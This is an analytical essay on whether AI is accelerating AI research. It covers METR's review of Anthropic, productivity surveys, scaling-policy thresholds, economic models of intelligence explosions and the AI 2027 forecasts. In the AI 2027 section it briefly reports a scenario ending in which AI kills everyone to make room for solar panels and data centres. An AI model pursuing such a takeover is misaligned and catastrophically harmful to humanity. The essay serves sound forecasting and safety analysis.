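For now, AI mostly assists human researchers. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, summarised METR as finding that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own", according to ETV Bharat. METR did see signs that autonomous contributions will soon matter more. Even if the doubling is real, people still direct the work, so Anthropic hasn't reached recursive self-improvement.

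METR also looked for bottlenecks, meaning shortages that could stop the acceleration however good the AI becomes. It considered the supply of new algorithms, computing power for training and experiments, and data, and found no evidence that any of them would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. However, METR isn't confident in this finding, and its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't examine it.

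### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees gave much higher numbers in informal emoji polls on the company's messaging system. On average, they said the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought.

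METR has good reason to distrust such answers. In 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR ran a randomised trial, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, with 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but AI made them take 19% longer. Specialists in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

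The trial used tools from early 2025, mainly a popular code editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and they are far behind what Anthropic's staff use now. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that METR had newer data on how AI speeds up developers. The trial is still useful evidence about self-reports, because it compared people's impressions of their speed with recorded times.

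The trial also gives a rough idea of the size of the error. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but the programmers thought it had taken 80. They believed they were 1.25 times as fast when they were 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overstate theirs by the same factor, their true uplift is about 8 instead of 12. It could easily be lower, since nobody knows whether the error grows with the claimed benefit, but an error the size of the trial's is much too small to account for the whole uplift.

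A true uplift of 12 can also be consistent with a doubled pace. Suppose a project needs five days of desk work and five days of waiting for experiments. If AI makes the desk work 12 times as fast, the project takes about five and a half days instead of ten, which is a little less than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a more careful model and estimates that doubling the pace would now require an uplift of very roughly ten.

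In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Thomas Kwa of METR argues from the growth in Anthropic's code output, which is easier to measure than productivity. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, and every hour of coding needs an hour of other work that AI can't shorten, even instant coding could at most double the amount of code. If output grows by more than that, either the other work limits coding less strictly than assumed or much of the extra code matters less. A reader favoured something like the second explanation, arguing that easier coding lets a company test many more product ideas without finding good ones any more often. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the argument, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

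### The automation index

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures, and if newer models rate AI's contribution more generously than people would, that could explain part of the rise.

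Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it measures Claude's share of the work, which may differ from its share of the progress. Suppose Claude leads 26 of a hundred projects, all of them routine, and together they produce a tenth of the year's improvement. People could still be leading nearly all the work that matters most. Claude's contribution to progress could also be larger than 26% if its projects free the best researchers to work on the hardest problems.

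The index's rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months would be a large shift even if the index is off by a factor of two. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from this trend that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. But companies presumably automate the easiest work first. If so, the last quarter of the research would take longer to automate than the first, and extrapolating from the early months would predict full automation too soon.

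### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic promised in advance to treat a large enough acceleration as a warning. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026 sets two conditions, which Cotra describes:

1. Anthropic observes, or expects, overall capabilities progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to its research.
2. The speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating research, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

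By the time it meets both, the company plans to be monitoring its own AI development and to have made its models harder to steal, according to 80,000 Hours.

In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The confidential version that METR read was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which readers of the public version had no way to know. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said an overall speed-up of more than two seemed plausible. Brinsa reports that METR used figures from the confidential version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

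METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks they may already have crossed the threshold by then. In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, a range that includes a doubling, though the card did not claim one. By the week of METR's report, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

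Cotra, who made the forecast from biological anchors in 2020 and now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Cotra didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. The reading is reasonable, but the two organisations use different baselines. Anthropic compares the new pace with the fastest earlier rate, while METR compares it with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which METR suspects may have been low. If Anthropic's fastest earlier rate was 20% above that average, a pace twice the average would be 1.67 times the fastest earlier rate.

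Other parts of the definition make the threshold easier to reach. It includes progress that Anthropic expects but hasn't yet seen, and AI only has to be a plausible cause of that progress. Because its index of Claude's role was rising so fast, Anthropic would have found it hard to tell investors that the threshold was far off.

McCandlish accepted many of METR's conclusions but said it is hard to know exactly how much AI is speeding up the research. On 5 November he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against the threshold. That analysis will be more useful if it includes the fastest earlier rate, because anyone could then calculate the ratio in Anthropic's policy.

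### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI measures its progress by the kind of worker its AI could replace. On 6 September 2026, it said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

"Under human direction" is an important part of the definition. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that a person had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours. By October, OpenAI's agents could finish 35% of such tasks alone, and tasks of several days are presumably harder. An intern who needed help that often would still be useful if the supervisor could spot trouble quickly, and the agents cost much less than an intern and can work on many tasks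 at once.

These results don't show how much sooner OpenAI's next model will arrive. An agent could complete every task it receives without speeding up progress if the researchers were waiting for chips. The closest available comparison is OpenAI's own version of the capabilities index, which has grown by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is a little over half of Anthropic's rate on AECI, although the companies may scale their indexes differently. Google DeepMind's staff found no significant end-to-end acceleration when they assessed Argon.

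So the doubling may be specific to Anthropic. The company may have automated more of its research than its rivals have, in which case OpenAI and Google should speed up as they adopt similar methods. If it instead started from a lower rate and caught up, it should slow down again.

### What the redacted evidence can establish

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say where they depended on redacted material. It concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". McCandlish defends the cuts by saying the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is plausible if METR is right about the cause, but it also means Anthropic will publish less of the evidence as it becomes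 more important.

Anthropic has incentives both for and against a finding of dramatic acceleration. It invited METR in while preparing to sell shares, and investors pay for the prospect of self-improving AI. But such a finding also brings Anthropic closer to its own threshold for costly security work, and makes Amodei's calls for a slower pace look harder to reconcile with his company's conduct. METR is a charity funded by donations, which removes the most obvious motive for pleasing Anthropic, though it depends on companies' goodwill for access.

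METR had thought that a large acceleration would be surprising, since new ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on computing power. Most of its staff on the project changed their minds after seeing the internal evidence, which makes their conclusion more believable than if they had expected it all along. They still disagreed among themselves, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that the redactions limited how precisely METR could report its estimates.

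METR's claim that Anthropic's models are improving noticeably faster than before, partly because of AI, seems credible. The factor of two is much less certain, because it depends on how an index is spaced and on evidence nobody else can examine. The 80% figure is even less certain. A year of faster progress, some of which may have had other causes, can't show whether each generation of models speeds up research more than the last.

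Public records might provide evidence that companies cannot redact. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined whether language models had increased the rate of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. These data can show whether AI is helping the world's researchers in general, but they are a poor guide to what happens inside Anthropic, because a laboratory that finds a better way to train models keeps it secret, so the public data omit it.

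The models will eventually become public, and Epoch can then test them without anyone's permission. If Anthropic keeps gaining 29 points a year, the best model it has released by October 2027 should score about 26 points higher than today's, even if the delay to its next pretraining run sets it back six weeks. A gain nearer 15 would mean that the acceleration had ended, that the index had overestimated it, or that Anthropic was withholding its best models.

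## Models of self-improvement and whether progress would keep accelerating

Anthropic's faster progress could be the start of Good's loop, or a one-time gain from better tools. If each generation of AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of research slows it down, progress will keep accelerating. Otherwise it will slow down again, perhaps after some very fast years. Economists have an equation for this, and several groups have tried to estimate its parameters. Some of their estimates imply that progress would keep accelerating, and others that it would slow down.

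### Good's loop as an equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to describe how research raises an economy's productivity. For AI, the quantity that grows is the efficiency of software, S. When better algorithms let a company train an equally good model with half the computing power, S has doubled. Its growth rate is

g = k · R^λ · S^(−β)

where R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. At λ = 0.5, a company needs four times the effort to double the growth rate, because researchers duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's results. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. At β = 0.5, the growth rate halves every time software becomes four times as efficient, unless effort rises.

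Companies used to raise R mainly by hiring people and buying chips. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, R can rise without more people or chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to S, and the growth rate is proportional to S^(λ − β). Good's argument does not include β, but in this model growth speeds up only if λ/β is greater than 1. Growth slows down if the ratio is less than 1, and software keeps doubling at a steady pace if it is exactly 1.

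With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the ratio is 1.2. Each doubling of S raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.1, or 1.07, so the next doubling takes about 7% less time. If the first takes six months, the next two take 5.6 and 5.2 months. The doubling times add up to a finite total of 1/(1 − 0.933), or about 15, times the first, so infinitely many doublings would fit into about seven and a half years. Von Foerster's population formula also fit infinitely many doublings into a finite time.

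With λ = 0.35 and β = 0.5, the ratio is 0.7 and each doubling takes about 11% longer than the one before, so software keeps improving forever but more and more slowly. In every case in the table, the first doubling takes six months.

| Improvement in software | λ/β = 1.2 | λ/β = 1 | λ/β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | 3.7 years | 5 years | 8.3 years |
| Next ten | 1.9 years | 5 years | 24 years |
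| Next ten | 11 months | 5 years | 67 years |

The three columns end up very far apart, but the first two doublings together take 11.6, 12 and 12.7 months. It would be hard to tell an explosion from a slowdown after only the first year.

Progress can also speed up suddenly without causing an explosion. Suppose AI takes over research and immediately raises research effort tenfold, with λ at 0.35. The growth rate rises 2.2 times, but the ratio is still 0.7, so growth slows afterward and returns to the old rate once software has become about 215 times as efficient. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point with a "reproduction number" like the one for an epidemic. Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below. Progress can be rapid even when the number is below 1, and a system can pass 1 before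 anyone sees progress accelerate.

### Estimates of the ratio

If effort and efficiency have both grown steadily for a long time, λ/β is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. A field that doubles its efficiency every year and its effort every two years has a ratio of 2. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) applied this method and more elaborate statistical ones to several kinds of software.

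| Field | Estimated λ/β |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 |
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Solving logic puzzles (SAT) | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The ranges are 90% intervals. Only the interval for SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true, is entirely above 1. The chess figure comes from Stockfish, which volunteers have updated often since 2013. This lets researchers measure how much less computing power each version needs to play equally well. Even this series jumps suddenly in 2020, when Stockfish adopted neural networks, an idea from outside the project.

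The jump shows why these estimates are so loose. One could measure the effort behind Stockfish by counting the few people who work on top chess programs, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. The small group can grow much faster than the large one in a young field, so the choice changes the ratio. Erdil and colleagues also point out that counting researchers may mean crediting them with gains that came from extra computing power for experiments. Often none of their measures of effort predicted progress significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference (λ = 0). That assumption is implausible, but the data are too thin to rule it out.

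Evidence from other industries is less favourable to an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. But better seeds don't do research, so these industries never had the extra loop. Their history is evidence about β, but it is little guide to what happens when R starts rising with S.

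An explosion would end when software reached its effective limits. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that software could improve by another 6 to 16 factors of ten between the automation of AI research and that point. Effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so that is 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. Forethought ran many simulations, drawing values for this and the other unknowns from broad ranges. Because those ranges are assumptions, the simulations are useful for working out what would follow from them but much less useful as evidence that an explosion will happen.

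The initial speed of improvement matters about as much as the ratio. In the case with a ratio of 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, software takes 5.6 years to improve a millionfold. At its recent pace, effective compute grows that much in six years, so the acceleration would hardly be noticeable until near the end. If the first doubling took one month instead of six, the same improvement would take 11 months.

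### Whether researchers can replace experiments

The equation treats research effort as one quantity, but AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. A company that automates its research gets far more researchers without getting more chips. How much this helps depends on whether good thinking can replace experiments.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how well researchers can substitute for experiments. If σ is above 1, a company can make up for a shortage of experiments by adding researchers, who choose and design the experiments better. If σ is below 1, the shortage eventually stops progress. At zero, adding researchers without more experiments is as useless as adding bus drivers without more buses.

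The table shows how much research effort rises when a company adds researchers but no computing power, if both count equally to begin with.

| Researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times as many | 2.0 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000 times as many | 2.0 times | 32 times | 266 times |

At σ = 0.5, even unlimited researchers can only double the research effort. An explosion on fixed chips would then be possible only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. In that case, a fixed team of people could have set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu (2025) consider this fairly implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

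They tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace people with computing power should respond by buying far more of it per employee. The four companies did, and the resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes an intelligence explosion more plausible.

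Whitfill and Wu then measured research computing power instead by the number of experiments it could run on models nearly as large as the best current one, and got an estimate of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value in the example of the drivers and buses.

The two results conflict because the price of computing power fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Frontier models grew so quickly that an experiment near their size became more expensive even relative to wages. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. Measured by the price of computing power, this implies that companies can easily use computing in place of other inputs, since its share of spending grew as it got cheaper. Measured by the price of a large experiment, it implies that almost nothing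 can replace computing, since its share grew even as it got more expensive.

| Data used | σ, counting computing power | σ, counting large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 company-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Another way of calculating compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu call the results of these checks qualitatively similar. That is true of the right-hand column, but the last figure in the middle column is below 1, the threshold that matters. The data are weak too. Whitfill and Wu knew only one company's ratio for one year, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance. Epoch AI has since estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only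 10% to final training runs, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the results here, but a ratio that changed over the decade could make the estimate based on experiments unusable.

The disagreement is about how much researchers can learn from small models. If a test at a thousandth of the full size predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size test, and compute limits progress less. AI with better research taste might need smaller tests than people do to predict full-size results, in which case the past behaviour of human teams would be a poor guide to AI-led research.

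Even the middle case, σ = 1, makes an explosion much harder. An automatic summary of Ho and Whitfill's 2025 article, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, gives their rough figures for a laboratory. Computing power grows about 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and software efficiency threefold, and computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort. Those figures imply that λ/β is just under 1 for all research inputs together. But on fixed chips the loop increases only labour, the other third of research effort, so the effective ratio is about 0.3. An explosion would therefore require λ/β to exceed 3. Several of Erdil and colleagues' intervals for software include values above 3, though only at the high end.

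### Measuring the whole loop

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing σ. They want to know how much a better model speeds up research in practice, whatever the reason. In their model, the acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

1. The return to research, which is λ/β for all research inputs together. They take algorithmic efficiency and research inputs to have both been tripling every year, so this is 1.
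2. The percentage by which research effort rises when the best model gains one point on Epoch's capabilities index.
3. The number of index points that a given percentage improvement in algorithms brings. From Epoch's data on training compute, they put this at 6.5 points for each factor of about 2.7.

The product exceeds 1 if each extra index point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the loop would sustain itself if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised the productivity of Anthropic's research by more than about 15%.

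There is almost no direct evidence on that number, so they made a rough estimate. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no convincing evidence that AI sped up programmers. In spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of about 9% per point. That is below 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure is lower because the engineers were probably exaggerating. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough but seems to be getting stronger.

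Later figures from Anthropic's staff don't change this much. By October they reported 12 times, up from four in April. If the company's models gained about 14 or 15 points in those six months, as METR's chart of Anthropic's index suggests, the figure rose by about 8% per point. That is no higher than before, though it compares two informal surveys and assumes that Anthropic's index has the same scale as Epoch's.

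The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. The table keeps the other numbers in the calculation fixed.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (first stage of training, at frontier scale) | 18% |
| Threefold (the figure used in the calculation) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all of training) | 13% |
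| Tenfold (all of training) | 7% |

The tenfold estimate is by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. If it's right and research inputs have only been tripling, 9% is already enough, and the conclusion reverses. Two members of the group call the calculation "very loose" in their METR note, also called *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Whitfill and Cunningham, 2026), and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper is more useful for showing what companies would have to publish than for its answer. For now, "not yet strong enough" is only slightly more likely than not on these numbers.

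The test may also be too strict, because it holds chips fixed. Better AI earns more money, which developers can spend on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop in a larger version of the model, where it can push the total above 1 even when the software loop isn't enough on its own. The chip loop is slower because the chips have to be built. They also separate software that needs less compute to train from software that needs less compute to run. Reducing the compute needed to run AI lets a company use more AI researchers at once, which also adds to the total.

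### Accelerations that run out

A loop that is above 1 today could later fall below it, because AI may be good at improving only some parts of the software. If two processes each use half of the computing power in a training run and AI can improve only one of them, the whole run becomes just twice as efficient even if AI eliminates that process's computing needs. Progress would look explosive for a while and then stop at a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues call these episodes growth spurts and expect them where results are easy to check. Some parts also have a fixed limit, such as code that already uses half of a chip's capacity and so can't become more than twice as fast.

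METR saw a small version of this in the NanoGPT contest, where AI agents found cheap improvements early and further spending then achieved almost nothing. Cunningham and Shetty's *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples by taking the low-hanging fruit. Whether this counts against an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly new models improve. If each new model can find improvements that the previous one could not, a plateau in what one model achieves does not limit what its successors can achieve.

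Algorithmic progress may also depend on computers getting bigger. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that it has been much faster for very large training runs than for small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm brings no benefit until a company has a bigger computer to run it on, so a software-only loop would soon run out of useful ideas, however many AI researchers it had.

One reply, in the appendix to the economics paper, is that companies may have found algorithms that suit huge computers because they were buying huge computers and had no reason to look for any other kind. An AI that had to improve itself on a fixed set of chips would look for algorithms that suit those chips. University laboratories already do some of this, but nobody has tried it on the necessary scale. The historical pattern is therefore a reason to doubt a software-only explosion, but not strong evidence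 against one.

AI might also become superhuman at making algorithms more efficient while improving slowly at other work. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration limited to easily checked skills is more likely in the near term than a general one. They expect such skills to include mathematics and programming, so the result could be many new proofs and better software, with little change to the rest of the economy. A narrow system might then discover something with wider effects, such as a way for models to learn efficiently from experience, but it could also do little more than raise benchmark scores for years.

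### What a doubled pace would require

In November 2026, after METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, Cotra worked backwards to how much faster its researchers must have become. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms. Training compute didn't speed up, so algorithms had to improve by more than twice the old rate to double the total. She estimates 2.5 to 3 times, then uses 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.
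2. Researchers are only one input to better algorithms. If they and experiments matter equally, with σ = 1, effort rises with the square root of labour. Labour therefore has to rise by the square of the improvement, which gives 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas faster. To keep up the new pace, researchers have to speed up further.
4. After several months at the higher pace, she puts the necessary speed-up at about 10 times.

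This is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported. She means that everything a researcher does, including thinking and reading, would have to happen ten times as fast, not that each researcher now has nine assistants.

The first step is sound if algorithms used to provide between half and two-thirds of progress. To double the total rate of progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast if they provided half of it, or 2.5 times as fast if they provided two-thirds. The square in the second step is a much bigger assumption. If labour has only a third of the weight, as in Ho and Whitfill's figures, the square becomes a cube, and 2 to 3 times becomes 8 to 27 times. If labour has two-thirds of the weight, the range is about 3 to 5 times.

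The answer is also uncertain because METR's measurement is. If algorithms used to provide half of progress, AI caused 80% of the increase, as METR guesses, and the necessary speed-up is still the square of the rise in algorithmic progress, then that speed-up is about 2 times if the overall pace rose 1.3-fold (the low end of METR's range), 7 times if it doubled and 18 times if it tripled. The match with the staff's own figure is less impressive because the calculation could have matched almost any figure between 2 and 18.

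Cotra's calculation is some evidence against the view that limited computing power would hold back progress. If σ = 0.5, as in one column of the earlier table, adding researchers can at most double research effort, so algorithms couldn't improve 2.5 times as fast. If METR is right about the pace and its cause, and Anthropic didn't also greatly increase its computing power for experiments, then researchers can substitute for experiments more easily than σ = 0.5 implies.

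The third step makes her conclusion harder to reach. Suppose algorithmic efficiency, staff and experiments all used to triple every year, with a return to research of 1 and equal weight on labour and experiments. If algorithms now improve 2.5 times as fast, efficiency rises by a factor of 3^2.5 a year, and research inputs have to grow by the same factor. Experiments still only triple, so research labour has to rise by 3^4, or 81-fold. Hiring provides a factor of 3, so AI has to provide the other factor of 27 every year, which means doubling the researchers' speed about every two and a half months. That only keeps the doubled pace from falling, and AI would have to speed up researchers even faster for progress to accelerate further.

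Staff at Anthropic say their productivity doubled within a few months. Cotra argues that better AI will speed researchers up again, and that if the gains compound, the "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. She is right to call it naive, because the pace could have doubled whether or not the feedback is strong enough to keep progress accelerating. The third step of her own argument is also a strong reason why the pace might fall back. It would be quite informative to see whether Anthropic's pace in 2027 is 3, 2 or 1.5 times the old rate.

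### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad rejects the idea of an explosion on more general grounds. He argues that it is an extraordinary claim, since it requires intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate for a long time, and that its supporters have not offered evidence to match. Several of his reasons concern why growth should slow down:

- **Ideas become harder to find.** By the 2010s, the chip industry needed about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the density of its chips.
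- **Bottlenecks.** A process with many necessary parts can improve only as fast as its slowest part allows.
- **Physical limits.** Chips need energy and materials, and their components can't shrink indefinitely.
- **Intelligence may grow more slowly than its inputs.** In chess and other fields, exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady, linear gains in performance.

The models can represent the first three objections. Harder ideas correspond to β, bottlenecks to a low σ, and physical limits to the ceiling, which Forethought puts 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. Thorstad is plainly correct that Good and Chalmers left out quantities that have to be measured, but none of these objections shows that the loop is too weak. In the chip example, the product also did none of the research, so doubling a chip's density never gave its manufacturer twice as many chip designers.

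AI also shows linear gains. Epoch's index rises by a roughly constant number of points each time training compute grows tenfold. But the index's scale is arbitrary, so equal gains in points need not mean equal gains in research productivity. If each point makes research 15% more productive, a steady rise in points makes research productivity grow exponentially. Linear gains on the index are therefore compatible with an intelligence explosion, and the question is how much one point adds to a researcher's productivity.

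Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is harder to answer. Accelerating growth is rare, and past cases, such as world population growth before 1960, all ended. A very loose calculation whose result reverses when one input changes is a poor reason to abandon a low starting probability of an explosion, or to be confident that one won't happen. His argument seems strongest against people who treat an explosion as the default.

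### Five to ten times too weak?

In September 2026 Ramez Naam claimed that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to produce an explosion. That looks inconsistent with the economists' calculation, in which the required increase is only 1.7 times, from 9% a point to 15%.

The 9% comes from treating a fourfold gain in engineers' productivity as a fourfold gain in all research effort, and correcting this removes much of the gap. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the gain in research is smaller because labour is only one part of it, and they cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With a weight of one-third, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6 times. Over 16 index points, that is 2.9% a point. The loop would then have to be about five times stronger, which is the lower end of Naam's range. The upper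 end would require the models to have raised research effort by less than 30% since February 2025.

The best reply is that early coding agents may have contributed almost nothing and recent ones a great deal, a difference that an average over 16 points would hide. OpenAI's use of its computing suggests something like this. It reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, and a company short of chips wouldn't do that unless it expected the agents to be worth more than the experiments they displaced. METR's finding of a doubled pace also came two months after Naam's claim. Faster algorithmic progress would also lower the threshold. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, it falls to 7% and the loop has to become only two and a half times stronger.

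Companies could settle much of this with a randomised trial, proposed by Cunningham and colleagues, of how extra AI capability affects productivity. A developer could give half its research teams the newest model and the other half the previous one for a few months, with the same computing power, and compare how much each half improved the company's algorithms. The teams with the older model would fall behind, so a company in a hurry has a reason not to run the trial.

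## The AI 2027 scenario and other forecasts by specialists

Nobody has measured whether Good's loop is strong enough to sustain itself, so anyone who gives it a date has to rely partly on judgement. The best-known forecast is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The group moved its dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report on Anthropic, the group's forecasters all said that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. Other specialists looking at the same systems expect to wait until the 2030s or 2040s.

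### The scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project after leaving OpenAI in 2024, already had a reputation as a forecaster. In a 2021 blog post, before ChatGPT existed, he predicted the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges most of the post roughly right, though AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years sooner than he expected, and the wave of AI propaganda he predicted never came. This assessment isn't independent, because the blog's writer, Scott Alexander, helped write AI 2027.

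The scenario follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain through these steps:

1. AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026.
2. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research substantially.
3. Faster research produces better AI researchers, which pass the human level around the middle of the year.
4. The loop reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

Meanwhile, China steals the leading American model and stays almost level with the United States. The resulting arms race gives both countries a reason to keep developing AI. In one of the scenario's endings, AI kills everyone by the mid-2030s to make room for solar panels and data centres, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*.

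A scenario this detailed is almost certainly wrong somewhere. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that the scenario's guess about its AI's goals was right. The timing was also uncertain. Most of the authors considered 2027 or 2028 the most likely time, but their medians were later than the scenario's dates, and Lifland's median for the coding milestone was 2030. FutureSearch (2025), which contributed forecasts to the project, thought superhuman coders might well arrive soon but disagreed with the dates for superintelligence. Alexander is more cautious than the scenario he helped write. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034.

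### The curve titotal objected to

The coding milestone was a superhuman coder, a system that does the programming in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. It doesn't have to choose the experiments. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* extended METR's trend in time horizons until the horizons seemed long enough for such a system. It adjusted the trend for the faster doubling since 2024, for the help AI would give researchers before then, and for the possibility that each doubling would take less time than the last.

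The writer titotal published a long technical criticism of this method later in 2025, much of it about the last adjustment. Lifland had given a 45% chance to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Like von Foerster's population formula, that curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months, no matter how short the tasks AI can do at the start. The table shows how long AI would take to reach tasks of one work-month.

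| Horizon at the start | Doubling every five months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 47 months | 31 months |
| 0.9 seconds | 97 months | 44 months |

If AI starts out a thousand times worse, the milestone comes more than four years later if the doubling time is constant, but only about one year later if each doubling takes less time than the last. In the second case, the forecast depends much more on the assumed shape of the curve than on what METR had measured.

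Lifland agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary and that the model should ideally have included several, though he found titotal's alternative less plausible than his own. He said that without any built-in shortening, the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 was much lower but still above 10%.

The group replaced its model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the forecasters now expected less help from AI before that point. Eleven months later, METR reported more of this kind of help than almost anyone had predicted.

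### Later, then earlier

In January 2026, Antena 3, citing The Guardian, reported that the group had moved autonomous coding back to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034 in its December forecasts. Malcolm Murray, one of the writers of the International AI Safety Report, said many other people had also pushed back their estimates over the past year as they noticed how uneven AI's abilities were. The shift to later dates lasted about three months.

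| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, with the AI 2027 model | Superhuman coder | Later than 2027 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Earlier by about as much as Kokotajlo's |
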